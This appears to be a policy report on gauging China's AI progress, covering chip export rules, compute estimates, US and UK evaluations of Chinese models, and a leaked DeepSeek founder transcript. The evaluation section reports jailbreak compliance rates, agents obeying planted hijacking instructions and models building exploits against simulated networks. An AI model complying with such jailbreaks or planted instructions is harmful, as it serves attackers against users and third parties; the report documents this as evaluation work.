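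Nvidia opposes mandatory controls inside its chips. Its chief security officer argued in August 2025 that back doors and remote "kill switches" would give hackers a weakness to exploit. This argument is strong against a remote shutdown but weaker against a signed reply, which gives nobody control over the chip. A few days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. If Beijing told Chinese companies to avoid chips with these features, Nvidia would lose legal sales, and smugglers would look for older chips without them.

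### Chips rented abroad

When a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, investigators need the customer list to detect it. A location check would show the chip where it should be, the customs forms would be accurate, and an end-use check would find real servers in the right building.

The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through the company Aolani Cloud. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, more than a hundred times the new rule's threshold.

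A cluster just above the threshold would draw less than a megawatt, so satellite images are no use for enforcing the rule. Instead, BIS expects exporters to keep evidence of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their ownership, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A data center that withholds this information raises a red flag that the exporter has to resolve before shipping. If companies comply, American officials will be able to demand the kind of customer data that ChinaTalk had to estimate by simulation.

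The rule has several weak points:

- It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks videos or products for users, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). ByteDance has a large and genuine need for these, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether the same chips are also training a language model.
- The threshold applies to one data center or a group of linked ones. A company could rent smaller amounts at several unlinked sites, which would be good enough for serving users.
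- It works through exports and transfers, so chips that never leave the United States appear to be outside it. The House committee had asked for separate restrictions on American cloud providers.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements are open to dispute, so some operators may challenge them.

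Host governments could supply some of the missing information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If Malaysia agreed to share those figures, American officials could compare them with Nvidia's sales records.

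## Judging foreign models from their public releases

Counts of chips and data centers indicate how much computing power Chinese laboratories could use. To learn what the laboratories have built with that power, analysts test the models the laboratories release. Most of the leading models are open-weight.

### What a release gives an analyst

An analyst who has the weights can run the model in private. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the Beijing company's model from the sharing site Hugging Face and ran it on their own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not see the questions, add filters or switch to another version halfway through. The staff also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests of science and mathematics, which confirmed both their setup and those scores.

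Analysts can also alter an open-weight model by removing its training to refuse harmful requests or by training it further for a task such as hacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only as released, so a foreign agency that modified it could probably get better results from it.

Analysts cannot test an unreleased model at all. If a model is available only through a paid interface, they can send it questions and read the answers, but the company runs the model and can log the questions or change the filters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, came out four days before the Chinese company Moonshot AI was due to release that model's weights. The two agencies ran only a selection of tests because of how the model was hosted.

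### Estimating training compute

Companies often publish a technical report with an open-weight model. If it gives two numbers, an analyst can estimate the compute behind the model's main training run:

- Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes the token, and in about four more operations when the computers work out how to adjust that parameter.

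DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives both numbers for V4-Pro. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens:

- 6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) = 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

An analyst who used the total parameters by mistake would get a figure 33 times too high. The correct figure is about three times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and about a seventh of its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which Epoch marks as speculative. At 30% of their peak speed, an illustrative rate, 10,000 H100e would finish the run in 19 days. One of China's best models may therefore not have needed a giant campus for its main training run.

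The estimate leaves out a lot:

- It counts each token once. DeepSeek's engineers describe notable instability and returning to earlier saved states, so they trained on some of the text more than once. They would also have run smaller experiments beforehand.
- It omits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens what worked. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models this way for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them.
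- It omits the compute that other models use to write synthetic training data.
- It ignores the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of a text. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens.

These omissions matter more each year. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training, the stage this formula covers, fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from about 5% to a projected 55% over the same period. If DeepSeek divided its compute the same way, the formula would capture only about 7% of the total. DeepSeek may use much less compute on post-training, but its published figures don't show whether it does.

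An analyst can count the parameters in the released files but must rely on the developer for the number of training tokens, which some companies do not disclose. NVIDIA lists the size of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot apply the formula to one of the year's most important Chinese models.

### CAISI's evaluations

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's best model.

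The security results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around refusals, its most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

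Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". About seven months after he spoke, DeepSeek matched GPT-5, one of the American models in that comparison, according to CAISI's own later measure.

In November 2025 CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. It scored 93% on one set of competition mathematics, compared with 92% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark where GPT-5 solved 74%. Its answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, so a tester who used only English would have missed most of the censorship.

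The next two evaluations, of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, used many of the same tests. The table combines selected scores from CAISI (2026) and the GLM-5.2 assessment.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive (hacking challenges) | 32% | 39% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 75% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
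| PortBench (software translation, not public) | 44% | 42% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 90% | 91% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 46% | | | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 was harder to subvert than earlier Chinese models. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it succeeded. It also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing software exploits step by step.

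The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 covered only cyber skills. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20 tasks. K3 also attacked a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

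CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench, and two weeks later UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 24%. Differences of a few points between models should therefore carry little weight.

### How the scores become a ranking, and what is wrong with it

CAISI puts all models on one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

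- Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400))

V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI compares the Chinese model's score with the trend in American models' scores, which gives a lag of about eight months.

The result depends on CAISI's decision to weight each field equally, however many benchmarks it contains. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks but was far behind in hacking and abstract reasoning, which have one benchmark each. Weighting all nine benchmarks equally would have shown a smaller gap. CAISI's choice is defensible, since three school mathematics contests measure much the same skill. But the GLM-5.2 assessment has no abstract reasoning benchmark, so its results are not fully comparable with V4 Pro's.

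Results also depend on how the testers set up the model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a special prompt from Z.ai. CAISI ran V4 Pro in a simple agent program with fixed budgets, and a developer's own tools might get better results. The comparisons of safeguards are uneven too, because CAISI tested the American models with their makers' filters running but tested only the weights of GLM-5.2, and Z.ai's own service may block more requests.

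Cost comparisons depend heavily on which American model the testers choose. In 2025 one American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best model. In 2026 V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI chose GPT-5.4 mini because it was the only American model with similar ability and price. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking skills, and found that a task cost $0.28 with V4 Pro and $12.50 with Opus. Both results can be right, but a minister who saw only one of them would badly misjudge China's position on cost.

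CAISI also belongs to a department whose head uses CAISI's findings to promote American AI. It committed to its tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, which protects against choosing tests because the model did badly on them. Outsiders still cannot rerun PortBench, because CAISI keeps it private to stop developers from training on it.

### Measures of capability lag

AISI, Epoch AI and CAISI all published lags in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a cyber estimate in October, for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

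| Estimate | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, on V4-Pro | Its own reasoning results with the best American models | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with American models in five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed models on a broad index | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber (from release dates) |
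| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro with closed models on cyber tasks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models on cyber tasks | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four months on average depends partly on a generous rule for ties. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The open model counts as caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of resamplings of the scores. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the central estimates, but their error ranges overlap widely. If Epoch AI had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average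 lag would have been six months.

Epoch AI also compared open models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. This made little difference, because China's closed models were no better than its open ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an interface, scored 149.1.

AISI's range reflects two kinds of task. GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short cyber tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated networks, which require long, independent attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had fewer networks than short tasks and treats the network result as weaker evidence. In 2025 it had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

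The choice of tests probably matters most. V4 Pro looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but only about as good as eight-month-old ones on CAISI's suite, which includes private tests. One explanation is benchmark tuning, in which developers adjust a model to do well on public tests or its training data includes the test questions. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks and thinks tuning is a plausible reason.

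CAISI's scores are weaker evidence of tuning to public benchmarks than they seem. V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 points behind on the private one, a difference that tuning could explain. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, had almost the same two scores as V4 Pro, so the private test may just be harder and better at separating strong models. Tuning probably makes Chinese models look more advanced than they are, but nobody has shown by how many months.

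A lag in months also measures only how long past catching up took. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. By then the best closed model had reached 60, and nobody knew how long Chinese laboratories would need to match it. AISI likewise warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

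Scores from different dates may not be comparable. By late November the leading Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points and the leading American one 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. An earlier Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had scored 51, but the later score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the index, not because Chinese models had got worse. The same article forecasts that tighter chip rules and defenses against distillation could produce a nine-month gap.

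Percentages can make the gap seem even smaller. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. V4 Pro was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 on the OTIS-AIME mathematics test, but GPT-5.5 had a perfect score and could not have extended its lead.

A model that is months behind can still be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

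### What laboratories hold back

All these lag estimates cover only models that testers could access. Epoch AI notes that the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, so the true American lead may be larger. Its database lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased and gives it no score. American companies have let CAISI test models with some safeguards switched off, but CAISI has no such arrangement with Chinese companies.

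Chinese laboratories have unreleased work too. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, two months after GLM-5.2 (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026), so Z.ai was almost certainly developing GLM-5.3 while CAISI was testing GLM-5.2. DeepSeek called V4 a preview, and one of the specialist models it trained while building V4 may be better in its own field than the combined model it published.

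A company's chip count does not rule out a much stronger hidden model. At 30% of peak speed, the roughly 90,000 H100 equivalents that ByteDance was reportedly deploying in Malaysia could complete a main training run ten times the size of V4-Pro's in three weeks. Whether the resulting model would be much better depends on the data, algorithms and post-training, which outsiders can't infer from the number of chips.

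Qian argues that American fear of a secret Chinese advantage is largely psychological, since Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations. Commercial pressure also makes a large hidden lead less likely, because a company that kept a far better model to itself for long would give up customers and investors. It would give up much less by hiding the model for a few months, and a state project that never meant to sell its model would not face this pressure.

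## Reading Chinese laboratories through people, money and documents

An analyst who tests a released model learns what a laboratory could do some months ago. Analysts study whom the laboratory hires, who pays for it and what it buys to learn what it plans next. Much of this evidence is in public records, although Chinese authorities have closed some of them to foreigners. In July 2026 analysts also obtained a much rarer kind of evidence, a transcript of what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had supposedly told investors in private.

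### The paper trail

Analysts often start with the author lists of technical reports. They look up each author's degrees and earlier employers, then compare one list with the next to see who has joined and who has left. DeepSeek made this easier in its V3 report by putting an asterisk beside the names of people who had left. But many Chinese researchers' names are identical when written in Latin letters, and an intern is listed in the same way as the person who had the central idea.

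Readers can also infer facts that a report leaves out. The delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on over 50,000 Chinese chips. It didn't name the chips, but said each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) ruled out Huawei's 910C and 950 series because they have more memory than that, and concluded that the chips were probably 910Bs or something similar.

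New hires hint at future projects. DeepSeek has hired more chip designers and is working on a chip for running finished models, according to Spider's Web's *DeepSeek miał być wart 74 mld dol. Jeden wyciek zmienił wszystko* (2026). Yet Liang says in the transcript that he hopes to buy chips at a reasonable price so that he won't have to make them, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Both can be true, since having a design team keeps open the option of making chips. An analyst who saw only the hiring would probably have been too confident about DeepSeek's plans.

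State investment is easy to misread too. In May, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that the "Big Fund", the state's chip investment fund, would be a lead investor in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. The largest backer turned out to be Liang, DeepSeek's founder, who invested about 20 billion yuan, according to the South China Morning Post. That is about two-fifths of the 51 billion yuan total given in HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？*. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that a different state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, did invest. The state therefore has a stake in DeepSeek, but that does not show whether officials influence its research.

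Procurement notices can show who uses a laboratory's products, because Chinese public bodies often publish the winning bidder and the price when they buy an AI system. Patents are less useful for tracking a laboratory's current work. China normally publishes an application 18 months after filing, by which time the laboratory may have released several new models.

### Zhipu's accounts

Companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose far more, and they risk penalties if they mislead investors. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to its prospectus, it spent about 2.2 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, seven times its revenue. Roughly 70% of that, or 1.55 billion yuan, went on computing services. An analyst can turn this into a rough number of chips:

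- 1.55 billion yuan ÷ 7.2 yuan per dollar = $215 million
- $215 million ÷ $2 per H100 per hour = 108 million chip-hours
- 108 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year = about 12,300 H100s running all year

The rental price is an assumption, and at $4 an hour the estimate would halve. The estimate is also an average over a year when Zhipu's spending was rising fast, so the company probably had more chips in December than in January.

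The accounts do not show how Zhipu used the chips. The same chip-hours would be enough for about 24 main training runs the size of DeepSeek V4-Pro's, if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed. Zhipu could have used them to train one very large model or many small ones, or mostly for experiments. A prospectus is therefore good evidence of what a company can afford, but not of how large its next model will be.

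### Where the researchers come from

Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. The think tank MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker counts NeurIPS authors both by where they work and by where they come from, using the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. China's share by origin rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022. Over the same period, the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell from 59% to 42%. Many of the Chinese researchers at the 2022 conference were therefore still working abroad.

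In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and nearly a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

In 2024 Liang told an interviewer that nobody on the team behind the V2 model had come back from abroad (姚, 2026, *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”*). Five papers cover more people than the V2 team, and Liang may not have counted a year's exchange. Still, anyone who relied on the interview would have underestimated DeepSeek's links with American universities.

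Data on talent is most useful for forecasting over several years. A country that trains and keeps more good researchers will probably have more capable laboratories. The data is much less useful for predicting which laboratory will make the next advance, or when. In the transcript, Liang attributes the talent gap with America to the gap in compute, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments.

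Departures may be more informative than hiring. Liang calls a stable team DeepSeek's most important interest, perhaps its only one. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) describes a ban on poaching DeepSeek's staff as the firmest condition in the funding talks. Several long-standing authors leaving within a few months would be a stronger sign of trouble than any slowdown in recruitment.

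### The transcript attributed to Liang

Around 22 July 2026, a 42-page PDF began to circulate in China. According to its notes, software transcribed a recording from 20 May that lasted 3 hours and 44 minutes, and an AI system tidied the text. They include a warning that names and numbers may be wrong and that the text does not identify the speakers. 姚 searched for the recording but could not find it.

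The meeting almost certainly took place. Liu had described a "four-hour meeting" online with investors in June, about five weeks before the PDF appeared. In reporting *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* for the newspaper National Business Daily, 李 and 温 (2026) obtained the record, and an institutional investor in DeepSeek told them it was genuine. DeepSeek then suspended its second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, according to people who spoke to Fan and Li.

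However, Feng (2026) notes in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* that DeepSeek has not confirmed the document. Bloomberg, for which Fan and Li were reporting, had not verified it either.

HK01, 李 and 温, and ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* relay the claims that matter most for estimating China's position:

- DeepSeek had about 20,000 H100-equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.
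- China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had got that far with a twentieth of the compute.
- The world's largest models use about 800 billion parameters at a time, compared with tens of billions in China. Training one would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s, which DeepSeek could not afford.
- Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies.
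- Those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

Analysts can check some of this against other evidence. Liang says DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of equipment in ten months. If the equipment lasts five years, it would earn six times its cost. In February 2025 DeepSeek published a profit margin of 545%, or revenue of about 6.5 times cost. The two figures are close, but someone who forged the transcript could have based the claim on DeepSeek's earlier publication.

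The chip count is harder to reconcile with outside estimates. SemiAnalysis had earlier estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes both the H100 and the much weaker H20. According to Notebookcheck, industry sources told Reuters that DeepSeek probably had far fewer than 50,000 H100s. If most of the 20,000 arrived in the spring, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before then. V4-Pro's main training run is consistent with this, since even 5,000 H100-equivalents could have finished it in about 38 days. The unit is also uncertain, because 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026) gives the count in "H-equivalents", not H100-equivalents.

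Cunningham tested the claim that four Huawei 950s equal one GB300. He found it reasonable for running finished models, but estimated that in training a GB300 is eight to ten times as fast as one 950. Liang applied the four-to-one ratio to a training run. By Cunningham's estimate, that run would need 400,000 to 500,000 Huawei chips instead of 200,000. If Liang used the same ratio in his planning, he was too optimistic about training on Chinese hardware.

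Cunningham also calculated that 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips running mainly DeepSeek's smaller V4 model could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day. He estimated demand at 3 to 10 trillion, excluding the free chatbot. DeepSeek could therefore serve its paying customers on Huawei chips, but this does not show that it trained V4 on them.

Liang's comment about noncompliant chips fits the American official's claim, reported in TBPN Digest's *Deepseek's next model reportedly trained on banned Nvidia Blackwell GPUs* (2026), that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Blackwell chips. The comment offers limited support for that claim, because Liang does not say which chips he means or what DeepSeek used them for.

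Even if every word is accurate, Liang had a reason to describe chips as the only thing holding DeepSeek back, because he was talking to people whose money would buy them. The lag he described, 12 to 18 months, is also longer than the three to eight months most outside testers have measured. He may have been more candid than DeepSeek is in its published results, or he may have been lowering expectations.

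The motive for the leak is unknown too. HK01 mentions a suspicion in China that investors spread the transcript to promote the second funding round, while ChinaTalk speculates about who in the audience wanted to undermine Liang's plans. Until someone produces the recording, analysts can rely on the transcript's general argument more than on any single number in it. They should be most careful with the question-and-answer session, where an editor could have attributed an investor's words to Liang.

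### How access is closing

Some of the original posts of the transcript soon disappeared, according to Spider's Web, though copies had already spread. Older sources have closed more permanently. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off foreign universities' access to dissertations and several other collections. Wind, a financial data company, restricted foreign users' access to company records.

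The Wall Street Journal reported that year that studies by American think tanks had prompted some of these restrictions. One of them, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records. The study showed publicly how much the records revealed, which gave Beijing a reason to restrict them.

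Some military notices remain public, and a later CSET study found 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. Neither study included secret purchases. The two studies covered different periods and used different search methods, so comparing their totals can't show how much is no longer public.

Chinese AI researchers have become harder to meet. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. With less travel, foreign scientists miss informal conference conversations that can reveal unpublished failed experiments. Intelligence officers also have fewer chances to meet potential sources outside China.

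Stock market listings may partly make up for these losses. DeepSeek has begun preparing to list its shares, though ChinaTalk reports that Liang delayed the plan after the leak. A prospectus like Zhipu's could show what DeepSeek spends on compute far better than the transcript does.

### What spies and intercepts could add

An agency with a source among the investors could have learned of Liang's remarks two months before the public did, and would have known who said what. An intercept of the call would have provided the exact words and numbers. Neither method would have required access to DeepSeek's offices, since, by Liu's account, over a hundred institutions took part in the funding talks.

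A few public claims by officials may rest on such sources. In 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and had large volumes of H100s, according to Tom's Hardware. The official did not reveal the evidence. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully obtained H800s, not H100s. The type of source rarely becomes public, but it did with the reported intercepts about Megaspeed's Alice Huang.

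Secret sources would help most with questions that no one at a laboratory can answer, such as what Chinese leaders have privately asked companies to do. A founder may not know, and a stolen company document would show only what officials chose to tell him.

### Does Beijing want general AI or industrial AI?

American analysts disagree about whether China's government mainly wants to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices or is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across most kinds of work.

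In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Those who see a race can cite this instruction, but it is less clear than it looks in some English translations, because the phrase is the standard Chinese term for AGI but can also mean "general-purpose AI".

They can also point to the state fund's investment in DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, openly wants AGI. In the transcript, Liang expects models that learn continuously, then models that develop their own successors, and only after that capable robots. HK01's *梁文鋒揚言不希望DeepSeek成下一間騰訊式企業 冀能實現AGI* cites a Bloomberg report that Beijing has begun to treat developers such as DeepSeek as national assets to nurture and protect. But Bloomberg compared them to steel mills and shipyards, which fits an export industry better than a race to AGI.

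Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He cites the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" program, both meant to put AI into manufacturing, health care and public services. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a priority in the latest five-year plan and a main target of a $138 billion state venture fund.

Chan also compares budgets. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. The gap is weaker evidence of intention, because Chinese companies can't buy all the chips they want. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to shortages of chips and capital. Liang says only a lack of compute stops DeepSeek from building larger models.

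Chan's view fits the published plans better. But it describes what the government wants, and some of the companies the government supports clearly want something else. A state fund can invest in DeepSeek for its cheap models while Liang spends the money on AGI.

The allocation of scarce chips would help distinguish the two views. If the transcript is right, DeepSeek's 16,000 chips are about 1.5% of the 950-series processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A government racing to AGI would probably have given more to a laboratory focused almost entirely on that goal. If Beijing began moving chips from internet companies to one or two such laboratories, or paid for huge training runs without expecting customers, the evidence of a race would be much stronger. If chip supply improved and most of the new chips ran existing models for factories and public services, Chan would probably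 be right.

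## DeepSeek's January 2025 releases as a test of warning

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI had introduced models of this kind only four months earlier. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by almost 17%, and officials, investors and American laboratories said they were surprised. DeepSeek had published most of the relevant facts over the previous year, so the episode is a good test of how well governments turn public information into warning.

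### A year of published clues

- 2023: Chinese media profiled the new company, including its pursuit of AGI and its 1,950-square-meter office.
- January 2024: DeepSeek published a paper in English on dividing a model into many small "expert" networks and using only a few of them for each token.
- May 2024: DeepSeek released V2, an open-weight model of this type, and charged so little for it that larger Chinese companies cut their own prices. SemiAnalysis was one of the few Western firms that wrote about it.
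- August 2024: An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, described DeepSeek's cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Liang Wenfeng was one of the authors.
- Autumn 2024: Some Pentagon employees were already using DeepSeek's chatbot, according to reports that The Cipher Brief cites.
- 20 November 2024: DeepSeek put a preview of R1 on its website and claimed results close to OpenAI's in contest mathematics. A week later ChinaTalk published an English translation of a long interview with Liang.
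- 26 December 2024: DeepSeek released V3 with a technical report that included its training cost. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, remarked on the tiny budget the same day.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper about it. Donald Trump took office the same day.
- 27 January 2025: DeepSeek's chatbot was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

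The cost figure that alarmed investors and the existence of R1 had both been public for a month by then. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that DeepSeek trained V3 partly to imitate the reasoning of "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". Anyone who read that in December knew that DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to help train its main one.

### The model and the firm

Of the things that surprised people in January, the quality of the model should have surprised specialists least. DeepSeek claimed that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it knew fewer facts in English. Outsiders had weeks to test that claim before R1 came out. Yet in late January Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was still asking "Is DeepSeek really as powerful as it says?", according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s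 DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill* (2025). An agency with a few servers could have given him a provisional answer within days.

Even the timing was close to what American officials had heard. OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan, quoted by The Washington Times (2025), recalled that before releasing its first reasoning model, the company told officials from the National Security Council and the Energy Department that it was four to six months ahead. By her account, DeepSeek caught up about five months later. OpenAI had not expected a Chinese laboratory to be the first to do so.

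Surprise at the firm itself was more reasonable. In 2024 DeepSeek was not among the six "AI tigers", the start-ups that the Chinese press popularly expected to lead the field. It had grown out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and had taken no outside investment. The Cipher Brief suggests that analysts could have found DeepSeek by following industrial policy, because Hangzhou, its home city, offered model developers up to 250 million yuan a year in vouchers for compute. That clue is much easier to see in hindsight, since the vouchers would have led analysts to many other companies too.

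The cluster was a better clue. An and colleagues report that ByteDance had built one with over 10,000 chips, so DeepSeek, a little-known start-up, had a cluster roughly as large as one owned by a Chinese internet giant. Its engineers had also built it cheaply, with servers that reached about 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard A100 system in a basic arithmetic test at 60% of the price. Five months before R1, the paper showed that DeepSeek had both serious hardware and unusual skill at getting more out of it.

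### What the $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek calculated V3's training cost by multiplying chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour for each H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
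| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

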